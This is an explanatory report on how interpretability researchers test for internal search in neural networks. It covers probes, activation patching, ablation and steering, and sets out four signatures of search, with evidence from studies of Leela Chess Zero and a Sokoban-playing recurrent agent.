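# Mechanistic signatures of search inside a neural network

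## Search, and the tools for looking inside a network

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing an action by working out where each of several possible actions would lead and taking the one with the best result. Route planners and conventional chess engines work this way. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) recounts that artificial intelligence and cognitive science have both long described planning as search through a tree whose branches are possible futures. In a conventional chess engine, a programmer wrote the search procedure, and anyone can find it in the code.

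Search can't be read directly from a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers (the weights) training adjusts a little at a time until the outputs are good. Some networks play strong chess or solve hard puzzles. Training may have produced search somewhere in the arithmetic, or a very large stock of rules of thumb that give the same moves without comparing anything. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. A network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board, because they usually turn out well.

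### What counts as search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) starts from procedures that nearly everyone agrees to call search. These tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine what remains.

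Together, the two accounts give a working definition of search with five parts. A system that searches has candidates, which are moves or plans it represents as options before choosing, and it also represents their consequences. It gives each candidate a value estimate, an internal quantity that measures how good the option is and affects whether it gets chosen. A selection mechanism then uses these estimates to choose one candidate. Usually the system also repeats this process, extending a promising plan or dropping one that has run into trouble. Repetition is the least essential part, since a small enough problem needs only one round. Each part may leave a signature, an internal structure that we would expect if the system searches but not if a rival explanation is true.

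The definition is deliberately loose in places. Taufeeque and colleagues allow rough evaluations and unfinished plans, and do not require the network to compute exactly which future position a plan would reach. NicholasKees and janus add that the candidates may not be moves. A chess player can search over threats, looking for the one problem that every good plan has to deal with, and a researcher who looked only for representations of moves would miss that search.

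It strictly requires comparison, though. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the network represents and that influences what it does, and a network can have one plan without ever representing an alternative. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent could meet that test by repeatedly repairing a single plan. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search, and the interpretation of some of the evidence from Sokoban depends on the answer.

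Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) take a purely behavioural approach in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They ask how to describe a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and rather than judging by its inner workings, they test whether an agent copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better with more time to think. These are sensible things to want from a planner, but they cannot show how the agent chooses, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes this point with systems small enough to calculate the mechanism exactly, and with language models of the GPT-2 family.

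### A game with two moves

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B. After A, the opponent can choose between outcomes worth 3 and 5 to the player. After B, the choice is between 1 and 9. The opponent always picks whatever is worse for the player.

A is therefore worth min(3, 5) = 3, and B is worth min(1, 9) = 1. The player should choose the larger value and play A. A player who looks only at the highest outcome, 9, or who compares the averages, 4 for A and 5 for B, picks B and ends up with 1.

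This game contains four of the five parts of the definition, and it is too small to need the fifth, repetition. The candidates are A and B, the consequences are the four outcomes, the value estimates are 3 and 1, and the selection is taking the larger estimate. But someone who sees only the move A learns very little about how the player chose it. The player may have memorised "play A here", or may follow a rule such as "prefer the move whose outcomes lie closer together", which also gives A.

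Changing the game helps somewhat to tell these players apart. If the 1 becomes a 4, B is worth 4 and a player who searches switches to B, while the memoriser and the rule-follower stay with A. This test is less conclusive in chess, because a player with enough rules could have one that covers the changed position. A better test is to find the quantities inside the player that correspond to 3 and 1, alter one of them, and see whether the choice changes.

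The same game shows how search differs from look-ahead, which means using represented future moves to choose the present one. A player who works out only that A leads to 3, and finds 3 acceptable, has looked ahead but has not searched, because the player has not compared A with any other move. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line of play, and say that they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

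### The parts of a network

Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer transforms a collection of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits its input into tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words, and keeps a separate list of activations for each token. Every layer adds its results to these lists instead of starting new ones, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens draw on which others. Between the attention steps, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately.

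A transformer uses each layer once per forward pass, which puts a hard limit on how many steps it can carry out in sequence. NicholasKees and janus point out that if a search needed the same evaluation routine at several stages, the transformer would have to learn a separate copy for each stage. A recurrent network feeds its earlier state back into the same layers, so it can run one copy many times.

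Networks that play games often have two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head estimates the outcome of the game from the current position. (Neither is related to attention heads, despite the name.) A value head is not evidence of search, because it rates the current position, while search requires rating the alternatives available from that position and using those ratings to choose among them.

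### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written search program. The network's policy head proposes moves to explore, its value head rates the positions that the search reaches, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). To study the network alone, researchers switch off the tree search and let the policy head choose a move after one forward pass. Anything resembling search must then happen inside the network, although the network's training data came from earlier runs of tree search.

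Jenner and colleagues studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the trained numbers, mostly weights). It is a transformer with 24 attention heads in each layer, 360 in all. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and information can pass between any two of them. The network computes a score for each move, called a logit, from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. A last step removes illegal moves and turns the remaining logits into probabilities. A program that plays from a slightly smaller Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. Jenner and colleagues place that clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

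The square-by-square layout makes the network easier to interpret because every activation corresponds to a square on the board. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess, unlike language, lets one list every legal move in a position and get a reliable evaluation of that position from a strong engine.

Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, which makes it awkward to edit a position and see what changes. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without the history. The altered network was as strong as the original. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead study a newer Leela network, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

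### Sokoban and DRC(3,3)

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of floor squares and walls, with some boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes. The aim is to get every box onto a target. The standard training levels have four boxes and four targets.

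Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A push that looks like progress can also block the route of a box the player has not moved yet. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class. Researchers have long used the game to test planning.

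Guez and colleagues, at DeepMind, introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of the Sokoban research examines. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory that it can keep or overwrite, and "Conv" stands for convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every square. The network's state therefore has the shape of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs all three of them three times before each action. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, count this as nine layers of sequential computation per action. The state also carries over to the next action, so computation can build up over many moves.

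The network has 1.29 million parameters, more than eighty times fewer than Leela, and its small size is much of its appeal to people who want to study its internals. Its training was model-free, meaning that the agent learned from playing levels and receiving rewards, without an explicit world model to predict what the board would look like after an action. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the agent received 1 for putting a box on a target, minus 1 for taking one off, 10 for finishing a level and minus 0.1 for every step. Guez and colleagues report that after a billion steps of training it solved 99 per cent of test levels from the easiest set.

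"DRC(3,3)" names an architecture, and the published findings come from more than one trained network. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 8×8 boards in a symbolic code. Taufeeque and colleagues used small colour images of 10×10 boards with walls all round the edge, which leaves the same playable area. Agreement between the two groups is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than if both had studied the same network.

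### Reading activations and changing them

Some tools, such as the logit lens, read a network's activations, while others, such as activation patching, alter them. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the two techniques by this contrast. The difference matters for all the evidence about search, because reading activations can show that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires changing the information and observing the output.

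A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations, such as the direction in which a box will leave a certain square. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its known weaknesses. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes how a large probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about probes of a well-known network trained on Othello games, because the first successful ones were nonlinear and might have computed the board state themselves. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run controls. Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board for comparison, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights.

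Even when a probe decodes a piece of information accurately, this does not show that the network uses it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" that may really respond to the number of pieces left, because the two are correlated. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly argues that decoding a language model's future output from its activations does not establish planning. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a linear probe that finds no candidates rules out only candidates stored in a form that a linear probe can detect.

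Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input. In chess, a researcher might run the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one pawn removed, then repeat the first run but replace the activation on one square, at one layer, with the one from the second run. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, the original activation carried something it needed. In the game with two moves, the altered input could be the one where the 1 has become a 4. If the network searches, copying over whatever represents the value of B should then switch its choice from A to B.

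Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Putting altered activations into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Altering only one component has no effect if another can do the same job, and restoring only one has no effect if the output needs both. The method also cannot detect whatever the two inputs have in common, and its results hold only for the kinds of input tested.

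Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero and sometimes by substituting its average. It is a quick way to find out whether a component matters at all, but it is blunter than patching, because zero may be a value the network never meets in normal running, and a drop in performance may reflect general damage. Ablation can also make an important component look fairly unimportant, because other components may take over when it is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these backup components and cite a study in which they compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

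Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction and lets the network continue running. The activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Lin and colleagues take v from features, which are directions that respond to recognisable things such as a threat of checkmate. Taufeeque and colleagues take it from a probe, raise the probe's reading for, say, "up" on one square, and check whether the agent's action changes to match. If it does, the direction can control behaviour, which a probe alone could not establish. The network may still make little use of that direction without steering. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that too weak a push may do nothing and too strong a push can make the agent act at random.

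The logit lens applies the network's output head to an intermediate layer, to show what the network would output at that depth. Sandmann and colleagues note that in standard transformers this amounts to zeroing everything that the later layers would have added. The lens can mislead, because the output head was trained on the final layer and may not decode earlier ones correctly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the lens biased towards certain words until nearly the end of one language model, and unreliable on several others. Leela needs an adapted version, because it rescales its residual stream after every addition. When Sandmann and colleagues built one and had the resulting policies play each other, those from deeper layers played better, so the readings are not just noise. But they show only which moves the network ranks highest at each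 layer. If a queen move leads at one layer and a knight move at the next, the network may have compared the two, or a later rule of thumb may have outweighed an earlier one.

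## Four internal signatures and the evidence each requires

A network that plays a good move may have searched for it, but three other explanations are possible. The simplest is a direct mapping from position to move, in which training has in effect stored "in positions like this, play A". Another is look-ahead along one line, in which the network works out where its preferred move leads but does not do this for any other move. The third is that the network adds up many shallow heuristics, each of which raises or lowers the scores of moves based on some feature of the current position, and plays the move with the highest total. Jenner and colleagues take this possibility seriously because earlier research found that residual networks, the family that includes transformers, tend to sum the outputs of many shallow circuits.

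All of these can produce strong play. They come apart when a researcher changes a number inside the network and watches the choice.

### Changing one number in the two-move game

In the two-move game, A (3 or 5) is worth 3 and B (1 or 9) is worth 1, because the opponent picks the worse outcome. Suppose a researcher finds the activation that represents A's worst outcome and lowers it from 3 to 0 without changing the board. A player that searches now values A at min(0, 5) = 0 and B still at 1, so it switches to B. A player whose rule doesn't use that number keeps playing A.

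This test is not enough by itself. Take a player who looks ahead only along A and accepts it if it is worth at least 2. This player also rejects A at 0, and in a game with two moves that means playing B. Some sums of heuristics switch too. Imagine a player who scores each move by adding three times its lower outcome to its higher one, a crude blend of caution and ambition. A scores 14 and B scores 12, so the player chooses A, but lowering the 3 to 0 cuts A's score to 5. (This is a generous version of the heuristics, since it reads the outcomes at all. Heuristics that read only the present position would behave like the memorised move.) It takes several changes to tell the four players apart:

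| Change inside the player | Search | Memorised move | Look-ahead along A only | Added heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (3 against 1) | A | A | A (14 against 12) |
| A's 3 becomes 0 | B (0 against 1) | A | B | B (5 against 12) |
| B's 1 becomes 4 | B (3 against 4) | A | A | B (14 against 21) |
| A's 3 becomes 0 and B's 1 becomes −1 | A (0 against −1) | A | B | B (5 against 6) |
| B's 9 becomes 20 | A (3 against 1) | A | A | B (14 against 23) |

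Lowering the values of both moves tests whether the player compares them, because A is now bad but still better than B. Raising the 9 to 20 tests whether the player accounts for the opponent, who will never let the player have the 20. A player who searches should ignore that change, and correctly predicting no change is as informative as correctly predicting a switch. In a real network, values such as the 3 are not labelled, and most of the work is finding where the network represents them.

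### Four causal claims

Search should leave four signatures in a network. Establishing each one requires finding a structure and showing what it does.

One signature is that the network represents several candidates at once. Before the choice is settled, it represents at least two moves or plans that it could still choose, including some that it will not carry out. If a researcher disrupts the representation of the favourite, a represented runner-up should replace it, rather than a random move. A direct mapping contains no candidates except the output scores, which do not count because a policy head gives every legal move a probability however the network computes it. Look-ahead along one line should leave traces of that line only. Added heuristics are harder to distinguish from search here because they score many moves at the same time, but they give no reason to expect the network to represent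 the opponent's reply to a move that it will not play.

Search also needs a value estimate for each candidate. If a network has these estimates, changing where a candidate leads should change its estimate, and changing the estimate should change the candidate's chance of being chosen. A direct mapping has no such estimates. Single-line look-ahead has one, which it can check only against a fixed standard. Added heuristics easily meet the second condition, because their votes add up to the score that decides the move. They should fail the first, because votes based on the present position do not change when a researcher edits a represented future.

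The network must then compare the estimates and select one candidate. The signature is competition between candidates inside the network, before the output, decided by their estimates. Competition at the output is not evidence of this, because every policy network ends by turning logits into probabilities, and one move can gain probability only if others lose it. Cutting the connections responsible for the internal competition should leave several candidates active where one used to win. Taufeeque and colleagues saw this in DRC(3,3), on a level they had built with two equally good paths. A direct mapping or a sum of heuristics has no internal competition between plans to disrupt, and single-line look-ahead needs only a test that accepts or rejects its one line.

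The remaining signature is state updates that repeat across layers or ticks. The network applies the same kind of operation to its own earlier result, extending a candidate that looks good and dropping one that turns out to be flawed. Gradual improvement alone doesn't distinguish search from rival explanations, because residual networks tend to improve their predictions layer by layer whatever they compute, and a single line of look-ahead can also grow one step at a time. A revision with a known cause is stronger evidence. If a researcher blocks the far end of the leading plan, a different plan should overtake it once the network has had enough rounds to carry the change back to the beginning.

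### From decodable to explained

Evidence for any of these structures comes in four grades. The weakest is decodability, which means that a probe can read the structure from the activations. This may establish little about whether the network uses the structure. For example, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used probes to find information about the opponent's future moves in Leela, but activation patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network uses it directly.

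The next grade is causal use, which means that changing the structure changes the output. Chess researchers usually measure the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct move. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers that probability from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. The fall shows that the correct move has become less likely, but not which other move has become more likely. A structure can also affect the output without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's look-ahead supports the correct move but the network plays a different one.

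Changing the agent's choice in a way the researcher predicted is stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short route and a long one, steered the activations towards the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by that route. General damage to the network would rarely produce that result. The location of the intervention also matters. Forcing the channels that encode DRC(3,3)'s very next action works almost every time, but those channels sit just before the output, so this reveals little about planning. Controlling a box push that the agent will make ten moves later is much better evidence, even at a lower success rate.

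At the top level, a researcher can explain from the weights how the structure arises and what it does. The weights are the same for every input, whereas an intervention shows only what happens on the inputs tested. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their account with explanations of language models that hold only for the prompt studied. Such an account also suggests new experiments. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, which enabled an agent trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level. Their account is still partial, and they could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels.

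These grades apply to each signature separately. Researchers might be able to explain a network's selection mechanism from the weights but barely decode its value estimates. The top grade requires the ones below it, because a reading of the weights is only plausible until someone tests it by intervention.

### Controls

Training the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of the answer the probe can compute itself. The random copy still carries a scrambled version of the board, from which a probe may be able to calculate the answer. Jenner and colleagues' probes reached 15 per cent accuracy on the random copy of Leela and 92 per cent on the trained network.

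Probes on the raw board test whether the answer is already plain in the input. For most squares in Sokoban, the right answer to "which way will a box leave this square?" is "never", so a probe that always predicts "never" looks accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right and R is the share of true cases that it finds. They compute F1 for each answer and take the unweighted average. A raw-board probe given one square scored 0.96 on "never" and 0 on "up", "down" and "left". Given nine squares, it scored about 0.4 on each direction, while probes on the network's activations scored above 0.9.

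The gap is large, but a linear probe on a small patch of the board is a weak control. Outperforming it shows that the network has computed something about the future that a linear probe can't read from the patch. For the next move, a network that maps positions directly to moves, without search, might do this too. The control is more informative when the decoded moves are further ahead.

Ablation experiments need to control for how much is removed. Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the stored contents of the 59 channels that they believed to carry the plan, and the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the plan group was larger, they also cleared random sets of 37 plan channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. Jenner and colleagues set a single attention weight in one head to zero, then separately set the head's other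 4,095 weights to zero together. Removing the single weight had a far larger effect.

Steering experiments need a control that uses random directions of the same length. In the levels where Bush and colleagues tried to send the agent itself on the longer route, directions from trained probes worked at least 90 per cent of the time, and random ones about 30 per cent. Without this control, a 30 per cent success rate might have looked like modest evidence.

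None of these controls addresses shallow heuristics, so Jenner and colleagues also used a smaller, weaker Leela network. They kept only puzzles that the weaker network failed, and for patching they chose board edits that changed the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. A shallow heuristic would presumably respond to the same things in both networks, but this assumption could be wrong because the larger network may just have better heuristics.

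The controls also don't rule out a correlate that the network does not use, because probes are trained only to predict well. Suppose one channel drives the network's choice, and a second channel correlates with the first but has no effect on the choice. The probe may put most of its weight on the second channel. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction would then mostly change that channel and leave the choice unchanged. In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this happened to earlier probes of DRC(3,3), including their own.

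Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) had a probe for the agent's direction of movement with an F1 score of 72 per cent, but steering with it produced the intended action only 7 per cent of the time. Part of this gap arises because the agent's own route matters only when it is not pushing a box. Another of their probes recovered the output of the value head almost perfectly. They think this probe was probably counting the squares the agent would step on, which nearly determines the value in Sokoban.

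### What researchers have asked for

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them and act under their influence. They deliberately do not require an explicit world model, as long as the agent predicts consequences in some way.

Bush and colleagues test these conditions by probing for concepts that a planner would need, watching how the decoded plan develops, and then intervening on it. The procedure can give a negative result. They also tested whether the agent stores a list of its future actions, up to ten steps ahead. Probes for those actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so they rejected the idea.

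The tests of the three conditions are not equally strong, however. Probes and interventions quantify the formation of plans and their influence. The evidence for evaluation consists largely of examples in which a decoded plan changes after running into an obstacle or a better option, and Bush and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Comparison between plans is not one of the three conditions.

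In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish searching from merely having a plan by whether the network compares plans. If they had found no plan in the network, they would have had to reject the idea that it searches. They did find one, but that wasn't enough to show search, so they also looked for several plans represented at once and for values that might decide between them. They found neither. They concluded that the probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan but "very little evidence" of search, although they still suspected it from the network's behaviour.

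In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a short talk given while he was still trying to replicate DeepMind's Sokoban network, Garriga-Alonso predicted that the network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of how well each served the objective. Because he stated this hypothesis in advance, the failure to find those evaluations with probes is some evidence against it.

Other standards require more, or different things. NicholasKees and janus quote the definition of an optimizer from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires the system to score its options by an explicitly represented objective. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) has a checklist for planning in trained agents, which includes representations that reach several steps ahead, refinement across ticks, revision of an infeasible or inferior route,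 and several partial plans that grow in parallel. Some of the items specify where to look in one kind of network, such as the cell states of a ConvLSTM, and would not work as a general definition of planning.

### Which signatures are necessary, and which are sufficient

A search must consider more than one option, but it need not hold them all at once. A program can evaluate A, store "A, worth 3", evaluate B, and keep the better one. A recurrent network could do this over successive ticks, and a researcher who examined one tick would see only one plan. So although simultaneous candidates are good evidence of search, their absence is only weak evidence against it.

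This report's working definition of search requires value estimates, but a looser definition could omit them. *Searching for Searching for Search*, a forum post mostly written in 2022, breaks search into possible substeps and lists comparing separately from evaluating. Comparing can mean ranking options without scoring them. A network that represented only "A beats B" would contain no value estimates to find, but many people would still say it had searched.

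A process that never selects is not search, but selection alone is almost no evidence of search because every policy network selects something. Repetition is not necessary for search, as the two-move game shows, nor is it sufficient, because deep networks of every kind refine their outputs layer by layer.

Finding all four signatures separately does not establish search, because a sum of heuristics can passably imitate each one. It can score many moves, output the highest-scoring one, and build up the totals over the layers, but it lacks the connection between the signatures. To establish search, a researcher has to change a represented consequence, see the estimate change for the candidate that leads there, and see the selection follow the estimate. If this holds for two or more candidates, then candidates, values and selection are together enough to establish search, and repetition bears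 only on how far the search goes. The test is demanding, and passing it on one kind of position would not show that the network searches on others.

### Can a network of fixed depth search at all?

*Searching for Searching for Search* argues that the distinction may be less firm than this. It borrows a contrast from Abram Demski between selection, which can generate and evaluate arbitrary options before choosing, and control, which acts by set rules, as a thermostat does. A forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network cannot run an unbounded search and has to approximate one with a series of heuristics. Selection and control then both become "variations on a pile of heuristics". The post then offers a definition of search wide enough to cover every reasonable case, but dismisses it as too broad to help find search in a network.

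A limit on the number of steps restricts how much a network can search, but it does not rule out search, because a network can carry out a small search exactly within the limit. Neural networks commonly use the function ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With it, min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The two-move game needs two minimums, which a network can compute in parallel, and then one maximum, so the search takes two steps in sequence. Conventional chess engines also stop at some depth and rate the positions they have reached by rules of thumb, and they are still considered to be searching.

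In larger games, a network cannot follow every line. With 30 options at every turn, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of four moves. Leela's residual stream holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers at any layer, so the network could not store even one number for each line. Any search inside it must be narrow, with heuristics picking the few lines to follow, much as the policy head does for Leela's hand-written tree search. Such a search should also have a limited depth, and Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at around the seventh move.

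The objection is weaker against recurrent networks, which can run for longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues made DRC(3,3) stand still for six steps at the start of each level, it solved an extra 4.7 per cent of levels. The benefit shrank slightly by sixteen steps, so this is not unlimited search either. They also say they cannot rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute.

The objection is partly right, because different descriptions can fit the same computation. For example, the post points out that merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. A network's steps may not match any algorithm that a person would write, so researchers who look only for a textbook procedure may never find one. The post recommends looking for substeps such as generating, evaluating, modifying and selecting. The four signatures closely resemble these substeps, and a researcher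 can test for each without deciding where heuristics end and search begins.

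## Future moves represented along a single line of play

Unlike search, look-ahead requires representing only one possible future. A chess network could represent that its knight will land on a certain square, that the opponent will capture it, and that its rook will then give checkmate. It could choose the knight move because of the checkmate, without representing what would follow any other first move.

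In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner explained what he and his colleagues meant by look-ahead in Leela by describing two procedures that would fit their results. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and choose the present move that prepares it. Or it might search by considering several first moves, working out good follow-ups to each, and using those to evaluate the first moves. Jenner said the experiments don't distinguish between the two. He would have liked to find a clear search tree, but had to settle for something much broader.

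### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a separate move, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move. In their running example, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to take it with the pawn from h7, which removes that pawn from the h-file. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate. A move's target square is the one where the piece lands, so the first and second targets here are both g6, and the third is h4.

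A network capable of look-ahead may not need it in most positions, so the researchers looked for positions where it probably would. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players. They ran the puzzles through Leela and a much smaller chess network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 per cent. They also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. (Cruz, who reused these puzzles, reports stricter cutoffs for the small network, 5 and 70 per cent.) About 22,500 puzzles (2.5 per cent) remained.

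The researchers need the condition on the opponent's reply to know which future move to look for inside the network. If the opponent had two good replies, the player's third move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

Filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent takes a piece the player has sacrificed. Most of the evidence below is therefore about sacrifices.

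### Patching the square of the third move

Activation patching needs a second version of each position in which the right move is no longer right. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small edits per puzzle, each of which added or removed a pawn or moved another piece to an empty square. They kept the edits that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent while lowering the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. They discarded edits that made the position much better for the player according to Leela's value head, because these often just create another excellent move, such as capturing a queen. They then chose the remaining edit that changed the small network's move probabilities the least.

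They then patched activations from the edited version into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. The edited square mattered most in the early layers, and the first target mattered most in the late layers. Neither result is surprising, because the edited square is the only difference between the two inputs, and the policy head computes a move's logit partly from its target square. In the middle layers, the third target mattered most, which there is no reason to expect from the architecture.

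At layer 10, patching the third target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. As a strict comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, and these maximums averaged 0.55.

If Leela gives the right move a probability of 50 per cent, the log odds are 0. A fall of 1.88 in the log odds lowers that probability to about 13 per cent, and a fall of 0.55 lowers it to about 37 per cent. But a move that starts at 90 per cent still has a probability of about 58 per cent after a fall of 1.88, so Leela would still play it. The average fall therefore doesn't show how often patching changes the move.

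It also does not show what information the square holds. The activations on h4 might represent that a rook will deliver checkmate there, or only some fact about h4 on the current board that matters. Jenner conceded to Filan that the patching and ablation experiments need some interpretation before they count as evidence of look-ahead, and that the probe, though clearly about future moves, shows only a correlation. The case for look-ahead rests on both kinds of evidence pointing to the same square.

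### One attention weight in head L12H12

If the network stores information about a future move at square h4, it has to transfer that information to g6, where it can affect the current move. An attention head could do this. Each head has one weight for every ordered pair of squares, 64 × 64 = 4,096 in all.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn and found that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention weight from the target square of the first move to that of the third is often large, and in 29.8 per cent of puzzles this weight is the largest of the head's 4,096. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

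Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, and had a far larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights, so such a large effect from one of them strongly suggests that the route from the third target to the first carries something important. The timing is consistent with this, since the third target matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first target dominates after layer 12.

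But a fall that large occurs in only a little over a tenth of the puzzles, so the head has a smaller effect in most of them. Where the first and second targets differ, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one. The network seems to use the backward route through L12H12 mainly in positions where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles show no effect in these experiments. Jenner and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and found explanations for them, but he added that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. That seems right, because the explanations came after the results.

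### Heads that follow the movements of pieces

Look-ahead should also involve working out what a future move would achieve. Some of Leela's attention heads have patterns that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square attends mostly to squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads.

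Suppose the third move puts a rook on h4. The network could use its rook heads to compute what a rook would attack from there. The researchers blocked this by zeroing the weights that carry information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move. They left intact the connection back to the square the piece comes from. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but it would be less able to represent what the rook does once it arrives.

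This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other types of piece, or on a random square, had little effect. The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation goes on past the third move, so that the third move had further consequences to work out. (The running example is too short to qualify.)

This is arguably better evidence of look-ahead than L12H12. It affects a majority of the puzzles, and the damage depends on whether the blocked heads match a piece that has not yet reached the square. The researchers acknowledge that these heads probably also have simpler functions, which blocking could disrupt. But that does not easily explain the controls, because a general disruption should also appear when the blocked heads belong to a different piece.

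### Reading the third move with a probe

The remaining experiment asks whether the activations identify the third move. Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same mathematical form as an attention weight. Let h₁ be the activations on the first target and h_y the activations on some square y, 768 numbers in each case. The probe gives square y the score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

plus a constant, where U and V are learned matrices that compress each set of activations to 32 numbers. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the square with the highest probability is the predicted third target. A second probe of the same form starts from that target and predicts which square the piece comes from.

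The researchers trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the third target mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12 (15 per cent on the random copy). Accuracy that high is possible only because the filtering left puzzles with a single correct third move, which Leela would find if the position arose.

The probe is given the target square of the first move, and in every puzzle that move is both correct and the one Leela plays. The probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether Leela represents a follow-up to any move it rejects.

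The probe also hasn't given anyone control over Leela's choice of move. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms performance, but that random changes have similarly large effects. He had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a specific alternative move. The chess experiments thus provide evidence that representations of future moves causally affect Leela's choice, but this evidence is weaker than that from Sokoban, where researchers sent the agent along a route they had chosen.

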